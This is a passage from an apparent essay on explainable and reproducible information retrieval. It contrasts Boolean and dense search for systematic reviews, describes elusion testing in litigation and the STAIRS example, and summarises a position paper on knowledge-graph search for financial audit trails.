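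A systematic review, which aims to find all the studies on a question, normally includes the exact query used in each database so that others can repeat the search. A dense search can be repeatable too, if the operator keeps the same model and documents and compares the query with every embedding instead of using approximate search. These conditions are hard to meet with a commercial product whose vendor updates the model. Even if another team got identical results, it could not criticise the search the way a librarian can point out a missing synonym in a Boolean query.

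Boolean search also gives reviewers a definite set of results. Tay notes that this makes an obscure ranking formula matter less, because a user can ignore the order and download everything that matched. Dense retrieval instead produces a ranked list that ends wherever someone decides to stop. Tay leaves open whether even ColBERT and SPLADE would be acceptable for systematic reviews.

In litigation, parties may have to search huge collections and hand over the relevant documents to the other side. Lawyers who use machine learning for this commonly validate it by sampling the rejected documents, a check called an elusion test. The test measures only the outcome, so a model that nobody can explain can pass it. STAIRS would surely have failed it, even though its keyword searches were readable.

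Financial auditors need to trace a figure to its evidence. In *Explainable Information Retrieval in the Audit Domain*, Frummet, Slany and colleagues (2025) give the example of a revenue entry that depends on several sales contracts, which relate to delivery records and approvals. They suggest storing these connections in a knowledge graph, a network of linked records, so that a search system can show the whole chain. For an expense claim, it might show the relevant policy and the approval. Their position paper includes no experiments, and they warn that companies rarely share the confidential data needed to test such a system.

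A chain of this kind explains an answer much better than a similarity score does, because an auditor can check every link against a document. But like a list of citations, it can look complete even when the search missed a relevant document. For example, the chain may correctly show that a contract supports the revenue figure, but leave out a later agreement, missed by the search, that lets the customer return the goods.
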